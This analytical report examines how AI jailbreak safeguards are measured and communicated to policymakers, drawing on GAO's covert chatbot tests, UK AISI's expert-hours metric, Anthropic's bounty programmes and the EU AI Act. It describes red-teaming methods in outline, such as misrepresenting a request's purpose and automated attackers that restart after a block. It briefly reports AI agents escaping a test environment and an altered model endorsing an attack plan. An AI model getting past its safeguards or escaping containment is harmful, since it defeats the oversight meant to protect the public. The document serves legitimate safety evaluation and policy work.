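The guardrails stopped all the prepared prompts and forced the investigators to improvise, but someone who reads only that guardrails fail may conclude that they are useless. The distinction matters for legislation because there would be little point in requiring safeguards that do nothing, but if safeguards already slow attackers down, a law could require them to do so more effectively.

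Lichtenberg's headline, which says Washington "caught" four chatbots planning attacks, is more misleading because it suggests that the chatbots acted on their own. The article is careful and includes most of GAO's caveats. Meyer's (2026) headline, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, makes clear that people prompted the plans.

### The companies' replies

All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI said GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT, and Google also pointed to newer models. The results may therefore not describe the chatbots people were using in November. Nobody has published a repeat of the tests, so it isn't clear whether the newer versions would have withstood the same investigators.

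SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, noted that the GAO had used a paid American account, a type the company considers lower risk and moderates differently. An attacker could also buy such an account, although the payment might help the police trace them.

Anthropic wrote that it did not dispute that "a determined tester can get harmful content" by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It also pointed to its layered safeguards, but GAO's investigators got past every layer that could have kept the information from them. Walsh agreed about the difficulty, saying that working out the motive behind a question "is currently beyond this technology".

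Anthropic also said it could not verify the findings. Because the tests were covert, the companies couldn't prepare, and the investigators could test the whole product, including account monitoring, as customers encounter it. GAO also had good reason not to publish the prompts and plans, but without them outsiders can't repeat the tests or check them for mistakes. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked. GAO could also give the full transcripts to CAISI, which could rerun the tests on current models and publish only the results.

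### The response in Congress

GAO made no recommendations. Hassan had asked for a description of the danger, and GAO left Congress to decide what to do. It concluded that the technology can be dangerous in its current state and that its misuse is "a growing risk". The tests support the first claim, but they can't show that the risk is growing, because GAO tested each platform only once and had no earlier results for comparison.

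Hassan went further, saying a terrorist could "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. She left out GAO's caution that the time depends on the user. She also said the threat was "no longer theoretical". ABC News provides better evidence for that than the tests do, reporting that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada have used AI to plan mass shootings.

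Hassan is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027 and plans an early hearing on AI safety, so the demonstration helped put the subject on the committee's agenda. But people can also conclude more from a vivid example than the evidence supports.

Hassan wants companies to report illegal activity to the police and to keep their protections up to date. GAO's tests partly support a reporting duty, because one company acted against the account only after the investigators had their plan. She also wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards, but GAO did not define "adequate". No current model would qualify if the word means that nobody can get past the safeguards, and even if it means withstanding investigators like GAO's for 12 hours, all four platforms would have failed in the spring. Congress would have to decide how much effort a safeguard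 must withstand, and from whom.

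## Hours of expert effort as a measure of safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how much effort a safeguard withstands by timing how long its own experts, posing as attackers, need to find a universal jailbreak. Until late 2025, UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It then published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of testing. Officials will use the report for policy decisions, among other purposes, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

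UK AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and over seven hours to break another released six months later. This comparison became the main public evidence that safeguards were improving.

### How UK AISI arrives at a time

The measure is the number of hours an expert red-teamer must work to develop a universal attack that makes the model comply with a high share of the prohibited requests. The model's answers must also be about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

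The number of hours depends on who is testing. UK AISI's team has spent two years attacking models from most of the leading developers, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. A skilled criminal group with better tools could be faster.

The hours needed also depend on the testers' access. A tester who can automate thousands of attempts will usually finish sooner than one who types into a chat window and risks losing the account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which has contributors from UK AISI, suggests that the developer leave testers' accounts open, tell them when it would have banned them, and add the time they would have needed to get a new account.

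The rule for when testers stop can change the number of hours as much as the safeguards do. GAO's investigators took up to 12 hours per chatbot, but they stopped once they had one usable plan. UK AISI's experts continue until a single technique works on many requests, so GAO's larger number doesn't mean that it faced stronger safeguards.

### The published times

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published UK AISI's findings on newer models in their system cards, which describe how the developer tested a model. These findings concern hacking, while the first two times concern biological misuse. The Anthropic *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

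| Published | System | Requests tested | Expert time | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Unnamed | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a publicly known weakness | UK AISI |
| December 2025 | Unnamed, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, using a new attack | UK AISI |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including long agent tasks | OpenAI |
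| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Hacking | A few hours | Answers to single requests | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Hacking | About two more days | Partial success on agent tasks | Anthropic |

The table is a poor guide to whether safeguards got better or worse after 2025, because the time needed to break the same model can vary widely with the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of UK AISI's red team, Davies (2025) describes one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests, a roughly 30-fold difference.

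The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 also applies to an earlier version of the safeguards. UK AISI's attack worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. Six hours may therefore be too low for the product that customers got, or about right.

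In July 2026, OpenAI reported spending over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. One chip would need about 80 years to do that much work. There is no standard way to convert chip hours into expert hours.

### What officials and reporters made of the figure

Ministers can understand how long it takes an expert to break a model's safeguards without knowing what a classifier is. That time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours between model generations, which the UK government's press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called a "roughly 40-fold improvement". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of policy.

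The press release acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable and that controlled tests do not assess real-world risk. But it omitted that the 40-fold figure came from two systems and covered only biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Computer Weekly then reported a rise "across multiple model generations", which sounds like a steady trend.

Readers also don't know what counts as a long time. In December, the government cited several hours as progress. When UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards the following spring, The Decoder wrote that it took "just six hours". Either description can be fair, depending on whether one compares the time with how long it took to break earlier models or with how long a determined attacker could keep trying.

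Another weakness of the ratio of 40 is that the expert found and applied a public attack in the first test but had to invent one in the second. The first test would presumably have taken longer if nobody had published the attack. If the seven-hour attack became public and the developer did not fix the vulnerability, an expert might break the second system in minutes too. Davies still regards the change as real progress, and he is probably right, since the public attacks he knew of were no longer enough. He also calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

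Chance adds to the uncertainty because the trends report gives only one time for each system. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of searching, and one search ends after seven hours. Only one in twenty searches would last that long if the average were 2.3 hours, and only one in twenty would end that soon if the average were 136 hours. The true average could plausibly lie anywhere between the two, so the difference between seven hours and six does not by itself show that one system's safeguards are stronger.

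### When the attackers improve

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's automated technique from February 2026 generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A tester with such a tool can break a model faster than before, even if the model hasn't changed. The time recorded for the next model doesn't include the hours spent building the tool.

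CNAS cites the GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 results as examples of the technique's effect. That is plausible, but the GPT-5.5 result is weak evidence for it because OpenAI mentions only six hours of expert red-teaming and doesn't describe the method. UK AISI could distinguish better attacks from weaker safeguards by keeping an older model as a reference and attacking it again with each new method. If both models took less time to break, the attackers would have improved, but if only the new model broke quickly, its safeguards would be the more likely cause.

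How well a published method works also depends on who uses it. Trajectory Labs, a company that tested Fable 5's safeguards for Anthropic, spent about five days trying to apply UK AISI's technique. The company got some answers to single requests and made limited progress on agent tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

### Anthropic's 1,700 hours

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak of its newest classifiers. This figure can't be compared directly with UK AISI's seven hours, because it is the total for everyone who tried, while UK AISI's is the time one successful attack took. If 100 people work for 17 hours each, the total is 1,700 hours, but no one has had time to try an idea that takes 30 hours to develop.

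Cunningham and colleagues ran the test as a bounty programme. Participants tried to find one technique that would get the model to answer all eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. After 30 hours, one participant found an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight. That attack would arguably count as universal by the majority standard the paper uses elsewhere, but the result of zero applies to the stricter standard of all eight.

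Another reason for caution is that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks that specialists like those at UK AISI can find. In the bounty for the previous version of the classifiers, no participant found a technique that got answers to all eight questions either. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

In 2025 VentureBeat reported that no participant in a two-month programme had found a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, but Anthropic later reported that someone in a bounty programme had found one. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of that design, participants found four universal jailbreaks.

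Cunningham and colleagues estimated the hours from when participants sent requests. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours for the bounty programme on the first constitutional classifiers, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to count serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, because this measure depends less on how much testing a system received.

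By that count the newest classifiers did best, with one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. An earlier classifier, the first to read question and answer together, had two in 226,000. At that earlier rate, testers would expect 1.75 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts and would find one or none almost half the time by chance. The test is good evidence that Anthropic made its classifiers run on far less compute without making them noticeably easier to break, but much weaker evidence that it made them harder to break.

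### Two statements about Fable 5

When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026, it said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. UK AISI had reported in the system card, published three days earlier, that its red-teamers had developed a jailbreak "within a few hours of access". Both statements can be true because of what the jailbreak did and how Anthropic defines "universal".

UK AISI's jailbreak got the model to answer single requests in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The testers took roughly two more days to extend it to agent tasks, where it "sometimes enabled multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls". They could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks. CNAS's summary of this result omits the word "sometimes".

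The system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". Anthropic's test tasks included writing ransomware and breaking into a target system, and some required long interactions. A technique that often fails before the end of one of these long tasks does not meet that definition. UK AISI's definition in the trends report is looser and covers attacks that work "across a range of malicious requests". The single-request jailbreak might well meet this looser definition, but UK AISI did not call the jailbreak universal.

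Anthropic's statement was therefore defensible on the evidence in the system card, but it could easily mislead. An official who heard only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak might think expert testers had failed, when in fact they had partly succeeded within hours. The testers were also still working when Anthropic released the model, and they thought changes to the attack might let it complete long tasks.

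The other outside tests were more favourable to Anthropic. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic put at around 1,000 hours of effort, and produced two jailbreaks that each worked only on a specific task. But participants attacked Opus 4.8, protected by similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. They also lacked the access needed to automate their attacks and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A private bounty on Fable 5 drew only 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

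UK AISI asked readers not to treat its times for Fable 5 as "a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards. The testing window was short, and the team spent part of it adapting its methods to long agent tasks. Fable 5 therefore shouldn't be ranked below GPT-5.5 because "a few hours" sounds shorter than six, especially since the Fable 5 time was for a partial success and the GPT-5.5 time was for a complete one.

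### Success rates and bounty prices

A test that measures attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts is easier to repeat than an expert's search for jailbreaks. Anthropic tested its first constitutional classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, and anyone with the same prompts and grader could run that test on another model. But a fixed set doesn't adapt as real attackers do when an approach fails. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on such tests may build defences fitted to the test cases.

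The two measures can give very different pictures of the same safeguards, as the Fable 5 results show. One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported that the model complied with none of its harmful single requests. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could adapt and start over after a block, completed 5% of its hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. UK AISI broke the single-request defences in a few hours. That time indicates how much effort it takes to develop a new attack, whereas the partner's result mainly indicates that copying a known one won't work.

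Bounties put a price on that effort. Anthropic's top reward was $15,000 in the programme VentureBeat described, and Cunningham and colleagues offered up to $35,000. They raised the reward to encourage people to look for universal attacks, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the safeguards were stronger. Likewise, an unclaimed reward may mean that the best attackers did not take part. A single payment of $35,000 spread over 1,736 hours comes to about $20 an hour, which is little for a specialist.

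The price someone would sell a jailbreak for would be more informative than the hours of expert effort needed to find it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers watch black markets and buy any jailbreak that a novice attacker could afford. They assume that a novice has less than $30,000.

### From hours to risk

Extra hours reduce risk only if they make attackers give up or fail. Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could estimate this effect. Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that an attacker would need answered, and each tester produces a curve showing how many requests they have got the model to answer after a given time. The developer adjusts each curve for safeguards it tested separately, such as bans, and combines the curves.

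The developer then estimates how likely a novice is to cause serious harm after a given amount of work, first without the AI model and then with the model but no safeguards. Safeguards increase the time needed in the second case. The developer also estimates how long novices would be willing to keep trying, and therefore how many would persist despite the safeguards. The risk added by the protected model is the final risk estimate minus the risk without the model.

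A model that someone can jailbreak in two hours could be safer than one that takes seven, if the quicker jailbreak has to be repeated for every question. Suppose an attacker needs 50 prohibited answers, and an unprotected chatbot would save 60 hours of work. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find still leaves a saving of 53 hours, so the safeguard barely matters. If the attacker instead needs a separate two-hour jailbreak for each answer, the jailbreaks take 100 hours in total and the chatbot is no longer worth using.

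Experts estimate many of the inputs, because there is little data on how long would-be attackers persist. The method also assumes that the testers are more capable than the novices they stand in for. It is still more useful than the number of hours alone, because officials can see and dispute the assumptions behind a low estimate.

Attackers can also choose which model to use. Davies reports that the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. UK AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable systems can still give governments and companies time to prepare for the same abilities to become cheap and widespread. How much time depends on the weakest safeguards among models that can do the same damage, and UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

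## Experiments on how officials take in technical evidence

British ministers heard AI safeguards described as a ratio of hours, while US legislators heard them described through four attack plans. No controlled experiment seems to have tested which kind of description gives officials a more accurate idea of what a jailbreak or an attack success rate means.

The closest study on AI security, *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), involved members of the public rather than officials. Researchers exposed them to attacks on an AI system and gave them charts and a gauge to help spot the attacks. One user decided that an attack had happened merely because the gauge pointed to a red segment. Another realised that her own frequent changes to the temperature setting could also move the gauge. The study gives no effect size, but it shows that people can take an unusual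 reading as proof of an attack.

There is better evidence on how officials read statistics about public services and on which emails legislators open.

### How policymakers weigh a number

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Only 21% were policymakers (government officials who run or advise on programmes), and the rest were researchers and aid agency staff. Each person guessed how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw the results of two made-up studies, and guessed again.

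The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the new results:

new guess = old guess + *k* × (study result − old guess)

Someone who expected a gain of 2 percentage points, saw 4 and moved to 3 has a *k* of 0.5. By the standard rule for combining evidence, *k* should equal the variance of the old guess divided by the sum of that variance and the study's. *k* should therefore be 0.5 when the old guess and the study are equally uncertain, and 0.2 when the study's margin of error is twice as wide as the old guess's.

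People updated their beliefs more when the news was good. In one main analysis, *k* was 0.17 higher for results above their expectations than for results below them, but the difference shrank to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers dropped the more erratic answers. People also seemed to pay too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain a result is, though that estimate was noisy and often not significant. They did not ignore uncertainty altogether, because when 308 of them divided real money between programmes, wide intervals reduced a programme's share by 8.4 percentage points.

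Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more confident in their guesses, although they knew less about the programmes. But the study found no significant difference in how the groups handled new evidence. AI researchers who think officials misread data because they lack training should probably not assume that they do much better.

In a follow-up, 877 paid online workers said how many tokens they would spend to see a study's result. Vivalt and Coville described the same level of precision in different ways and compared the workers' offers with what the information was worth.

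| Description of the study | Offer for the most precise result | Offer for the least precise result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Equivalent sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |
| What the information was worth | 39.8 | 4.9 |

Sample sizes brought the offers nearer to the right value, but not close to it. The workers also paid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that carried identical information, so many of them misunderstood what an interval is. Nobody tried this task on officials, but some evidence suggests that they respond to sample size too. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2019) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors and other officials would pay to learn research results, changed their beliefs when they heard them, and valued larger studies more.

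The UK government's "40-fold improvement" in safeguards was a favourable result based on only two systems. If these results apply here, officials would tend to overestimate what it shows, and telling them "two systems, one search each" would correct this better than giving them a statistical range.

### Figures that conflict with an official's views

In November 2014, 954 Danish city councillors took part in survey experiments that tested whether they could read a simple table. One version gave the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools, and the councillors had to work out which school did better. The right answer was the school where 84% of parents were satisfied, compared with 75% at the other.

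When the schools were labelled A and B, roughly three quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the schools labelled public and private. Across this test and a similar one on road maintenance, between 84% and 98% of councillors answered correctly when the figures fitted their views on privatisation, compared with only 38% to 61% of those whose views conflicted most with the figures. Ordinary Danes showed a similar, slightly weaker pattern.

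In a third experiment, the councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures that all pointed the same way. Where the private provider did better, the gap between the two camps grew from 28 to 50 percentage points, mainly because the figures helped councillors who already agreed with them. The growth was not statistically significant where the public provider did better, so the safest conclusion is that more data did not close the gap.

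Privatisation has long been disputed in Danish politics, but most officials probably have no settled view about jailbreaks. They may well have views about a particular company, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. A tester who wants officials to read a table of results accurately could label the products A and B until the officials have read it, as GAO did with its four chatbots.

Party can also affect whether a legislator reads the evidence at all. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) describes a trial in which researchers emailed legislators about childhood adversity. Adding figures on what it cost the legislator's own state raised engagement, but only among Democrats.

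Policymakers also weigh who recommends a programme and where the evidence comes from. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) had policymakers choose between hypothetical programmes. The policymakers would accept an effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 6.4 points smaller if it had an impact evaluation from their own country. Most such programmes raise enrolment by less than 5.4 points. A preference for local advice can be sensible for schools, because a programme that works in one country may fail in another. It makes less sense for jailbreaks, which work the same way everywhere, but officials may apply it anyway. An American official might, for example, trust CAISI's tests over equally good British ones.

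### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

In the largest experiment on legislators and AI, a study of attention, Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*) emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices on behalf of an AI think tank. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story, expert information or only a description of the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

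Expert information and stories did about equally well, raising engagement over the plain description by 28% and 34% respectively. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices had responded to the plain email, 13.4% would have responded to a story. The experiment counted clicking a link, or signing up for or attending an online seminar, as engagement, but did not test what anyone understood.

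In trials on other subjects, techniques for attracting officials' attention had mixed results. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five trials on substance use, each involving 5,946 to 11,212 emails to legislators. In the first two, significantly more people clicked on the fact sheet when the sender told a story from their own life. But in four trials on climate change, each with more than 6,600 US policymakers, a plain message got more clicks than versions that stressed numbers, used emotional language or appealed to social norms.

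Timing may matter as much as style. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers sent fact sheets matched to current legislative priorities to a random selection of US state legislators who dealt with health. Those legislators later produced 24% more social media posts that used research language about the disease than a control group did. This suggests that an explainer on jailbreaks would do better while a committee is considering a related bill than at other times. However, using research language in posts doesn't show that the legislators understood it.

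Only studies of the public measure whether stories change minds, and the effects can be large. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an online experiment with about 6,000 people that measured how strongly they believed government responds to citizens. Information about a US climate law strengthened this belief by 0.07 standard deviations. A short fictional film about climate campaigners strengthened it by 0.5, enough to move a typical viewer above about 69% of the people who had not seen it.

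Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) included a topic closer to security in *The As-If Machine*. They had people write stories with an AI system about their own lives under different policies, and compared the effects with those of a standard short scenario. The personal stories shifted attitudes on satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations but on science funding by only 0.16, even though they made both subjects feel closer by almost the same amount. Perhaps people started with weaker opinions about satellites. If so, a story about a jailbreak could strongly affect an official who has never thought about jailbreaks.

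The persuasive power of stories is a reason to use them with caution, because a vivid story can move people whether or not the danger in it is typical. None of these experiments tested whether readers came away with a more accurate view of the risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and favours talking about near-term harms, such as lost jobs, over human extinction. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, and their aim is to mobilise the public, whereas an adviser should aim to inform officials accurately.

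### What "jailbreak", "guardrail" and "patch" suggest

Officials also get a short explanation from the terms themselves. All three are metaphors, and each is misleading in ways that could affect a decision.

In a typical jailbreak, a user words a prompt so that the model answers it despite its safeguards. Nothing leaves the company's computers, and the same safeguards apply to the next user. But the word "jailbreak" suggests that a prisoner has got out. That better fits the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, which people call a "breakout" or an "escape". An official who hears "jailbreak" and "escape" in the same month could easily think they refer to the same problem.

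The House Committee on Homeland Security gave "jailbroken" another meaning when it called its April 2026 session a demonstration of "jailbroken" AI. The refusals in those models had been disabled before anyone entered a prompt. If a user tricks a commercial chatbot, the company can block the technique or close the account, but neither measure works on an altered model running on someone's own computer.

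Someone who pictures a safety classifier as a roadside guardrail will probably take one successful bypass to mean that the builder left a gap, but even a well-built classifier misses some requests. A guardrail stands along a known edge and stops every car that hits it and no others, while a classifier has no clear edge to follow and also stops some harmless requests. An attacker whose request is blocked can also reword it and try again.

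The word "patch" comes from ordinary software, where a vendor replaces faulty code and closes that hole for everyone who installs the update. Retraining a classifier doesn't guarantee that it will stop new wordings of an attack, and later changes can undo the repair. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that attack success fell from 5.76% against Opus 4.8 to 2.72% against Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% with a minor update. The success rate of the cheapest attacks in the study, which relied on a single persuasive prompt, rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. An official who has been told that a company "patched" a jailbreak should therefore ask for a new test after each release.

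Any estimate of how much harm the metaphors do is a guess. A researcher could test this cheaply by giving half a group of officials a report about "a jailbreak" and the other half the same report about "a prompt that gets past the safeguards", then asking everyone what they would order the company to do.

### Public red-teaming and the 2023 DEF CON exercise

A demonstration avoids some of these problems because officials see the model's answers for themselves. The best-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from eight organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

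OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) excerpts the organisers' report, which covers more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. The most successful approaches, such as asking the model to write a story, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. People could also get false answers by accident, because a model tended to agree with a user who sounded authoritative. Both findings would help an official see why filtering out suspicious-looking prompts isn't enough.

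The data can't show which company's safeguards were best. The organisers did not label the conversations by company, and some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied models with extra layers of protection. The results also depend on the tasks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that different instructions for automated red-teaming led to different attacks and harms. An official who reads the results of any such exercise should also read what the organisers asked people to do.

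The White House had announced the exercise in May 2023, and its science office helped design it. Alan Mislove of that office wrote at the end of August that the event had shown that outside red-teaming is an effective way to find new risks (Mislove 2023, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*). He also wrote that the results were still being analysed, so his conclusion rested on thousands of people being able to do the work rather than on what they had found.

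Crouse (2023), in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that the data went to the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. That October, President Biden ordered companies building the most advanced systems to red-team them and report the results to the government before release, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses*. The administration had backed red-teaming since May, before the event, and by the time Mislove wrote, it had also obtained voluntary promises of outside testing from AI companies. The event may still have made the policy easier to defend.

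Governments have kept using the format. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a NIST pilot in late 2024, in which participants attacked three models, and a Singaporean exercise on bias across nine countries and languages. Policymakers and regulators were invited to apply to the NIST pilot alongside engineers, which would have been a good opportunity to measure what officials learn by attacking a model themselves.

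### Demonstrations on Capitol Hill

At a Capitol Hill session in January 2024, about 100 lawmakers, staff and others tried out chatbots with hackers, according to Axios' *Hackers bring AI security tests to Capitol Hill* (2024). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, held an exhibition for Congress in February 2025, described in its *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025). NCITE, the counterterrorism centre that ran the House session in April 2026, returned on 1 September with seven laptop stations.

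NCITE (2026) describes three congressional staff members who got an attack plan from an altered model and then asked it, "Should I do this?" The model replied, "Yes, you should." One staff member called it "a real wake-up call". Department of Homeland Security official Pedro Allende said that typing the question oneself is "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson".

The visitors learned some true and useful things. Representative Don Bacon had not known that such models existed, and NCITE counts more than 5,000 that anyone can download free and run without leaving a trace. The exchange that shocked the staff is less informative, because a model altered to stop refusing will tend to agree to whatever the user proposes. Its "yes" is weak evidence that it would encourage an attack on its own. A staff member could leave believing either that unprotected models are easy to get or that AI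 systems encourage terrorism, and the two beliefs would lead to different laws.

NCITE's accounts describe people's reactions but include no test of their beliefs before and after. The effect on legislation is also unclear. The committee had already passed a bill by Representative August Pfluger requiring yearly assessments of terrorist use of generative AI, the newsletter Control Plane reports, so the April session can't have prompted it. By contrast, within days of OpenAI's disclosure of a real incident in July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

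Organisers could measure the effect of a demonstration by choosing at random who sees it first. The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he briefed about 75 members of a state legislature on real bills, choosing at random who received information, to see whether it changed their positions. NCITE could have invited a random half of those who signed up in April, asked both halves the same factual questions, and invited the other half in September.

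### One finding written three ways

Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker and a set of hacking tasks, and an adviser could present a finding from that test in different ways.

Stated as a rate, the finding is "The attacker completed 5% of the tasks." The experiments on belief suggest that an official who hoped the safeguards worked would give this low figure too much weight and pay too little attention to its precision. Researchers should therefore report the number of tasks with the rate. One success in 20 tasks is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. With 50 successes in 1,000 tasks, the range is about 4% to 7%.

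The adviser should also say what kind of attack the rate covers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends reporting the gap between known and new attacks, because a model may have learned to refuse particular wordings without becoming safer in general. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish errors in measuring a rate from a poor choice of what to measure, and a larger sample helps only with measurement errors. The advice on sample size carries over moderately well, since Brazilian officials and online workers both responded to sample size, though neither group was reading about security.

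A comparison with existing tools would read: "The same attacker completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8, an older model." An official could see from this that, for these tasks, the attacker would do better with a product already on sale. The Danish results suggest that most officials can follow such a comparison, at least unless the company names bring up something they feel strongly about. The preference for local experts suggests that an American official would believe it more readily from CAISI than from Anthropic. Both predictions are extrapolated from studies about schools and roads. The comparison also leaves out any task that only Fable 5 can do, and those tasks were what worried officials in June.

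The story might read: "A program posing as a criminal asked Fable 5 for help with an attack. When the model blocked the request, the program opened a new conversation and tried another approach. It did this for task after task and succeeded about one time in twenty." Legislators would be more likely to click on this story than on a plain notice, but probably no more likely than on a good fact sheet. Of the predictions here, this one transfers best from existing research, because Schiff and Schiff tested real legislative offices on AI policy. The story might also change minds more than the success rate alone would, but the evidence for that comes from the public, and from films and personal narratives much richer than a three-sentence story.

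An adviser could also leave out "about one time in twenty" and describe a single success. Every remaining sentence would be true, and nothing in the experiments suggests that fewer people would click.

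## Robustness in the EU AI Act

Unlike advisers, legislators have to describe failures before they happen, in words that companies can follow and courts can apply. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires some AI systems to be robust but does not define robustness. Engineers usually use the word for resistance to both accidents and attacks, but the Act's main article on the subject uses "robustness" for accidents and "cybersecurity" for attacks.

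### How one principle became two

The Act's concept of robustness came from an expert group that the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed to write ethics guidelines for AI. The guidelines, published in 2019, included a principle called "technical robustness and safety", under which a system should reliably behave as intended and cause as little unexpected harm as possible. The principle covered resilience to attacks but didn't mention cybersecurity, according to Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. A Commission white paper in 2020 still included resilience to attacks under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, was the first official document to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it moved resilience to attacks under cybersecurity.

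Recital 27 of the final Act keeps the older idea, describing technical robustness as including resilience against attempts to alter how a system works. Recitals explain a law's purpose but are not strictly binding. A company that reads both the recital and the binding article will therefore find two meanings of "robustness".

The Commission also had to justify regulating robustness. In its impact assessment, it conceded that companies already have a commercial reason to sell products that work, but argued that a legal duty would force substandard companies to improve. This argument is stronger when a failure harms someone other than the customer, such as a wrongly rejected job applicant.

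### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 applies only to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. A chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could misuse it, so Article 15 would not automatically cover general-purpose products like the four that GAO tested. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the official text.

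Paragraph 1 of Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. This general duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, because the article contains none. Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

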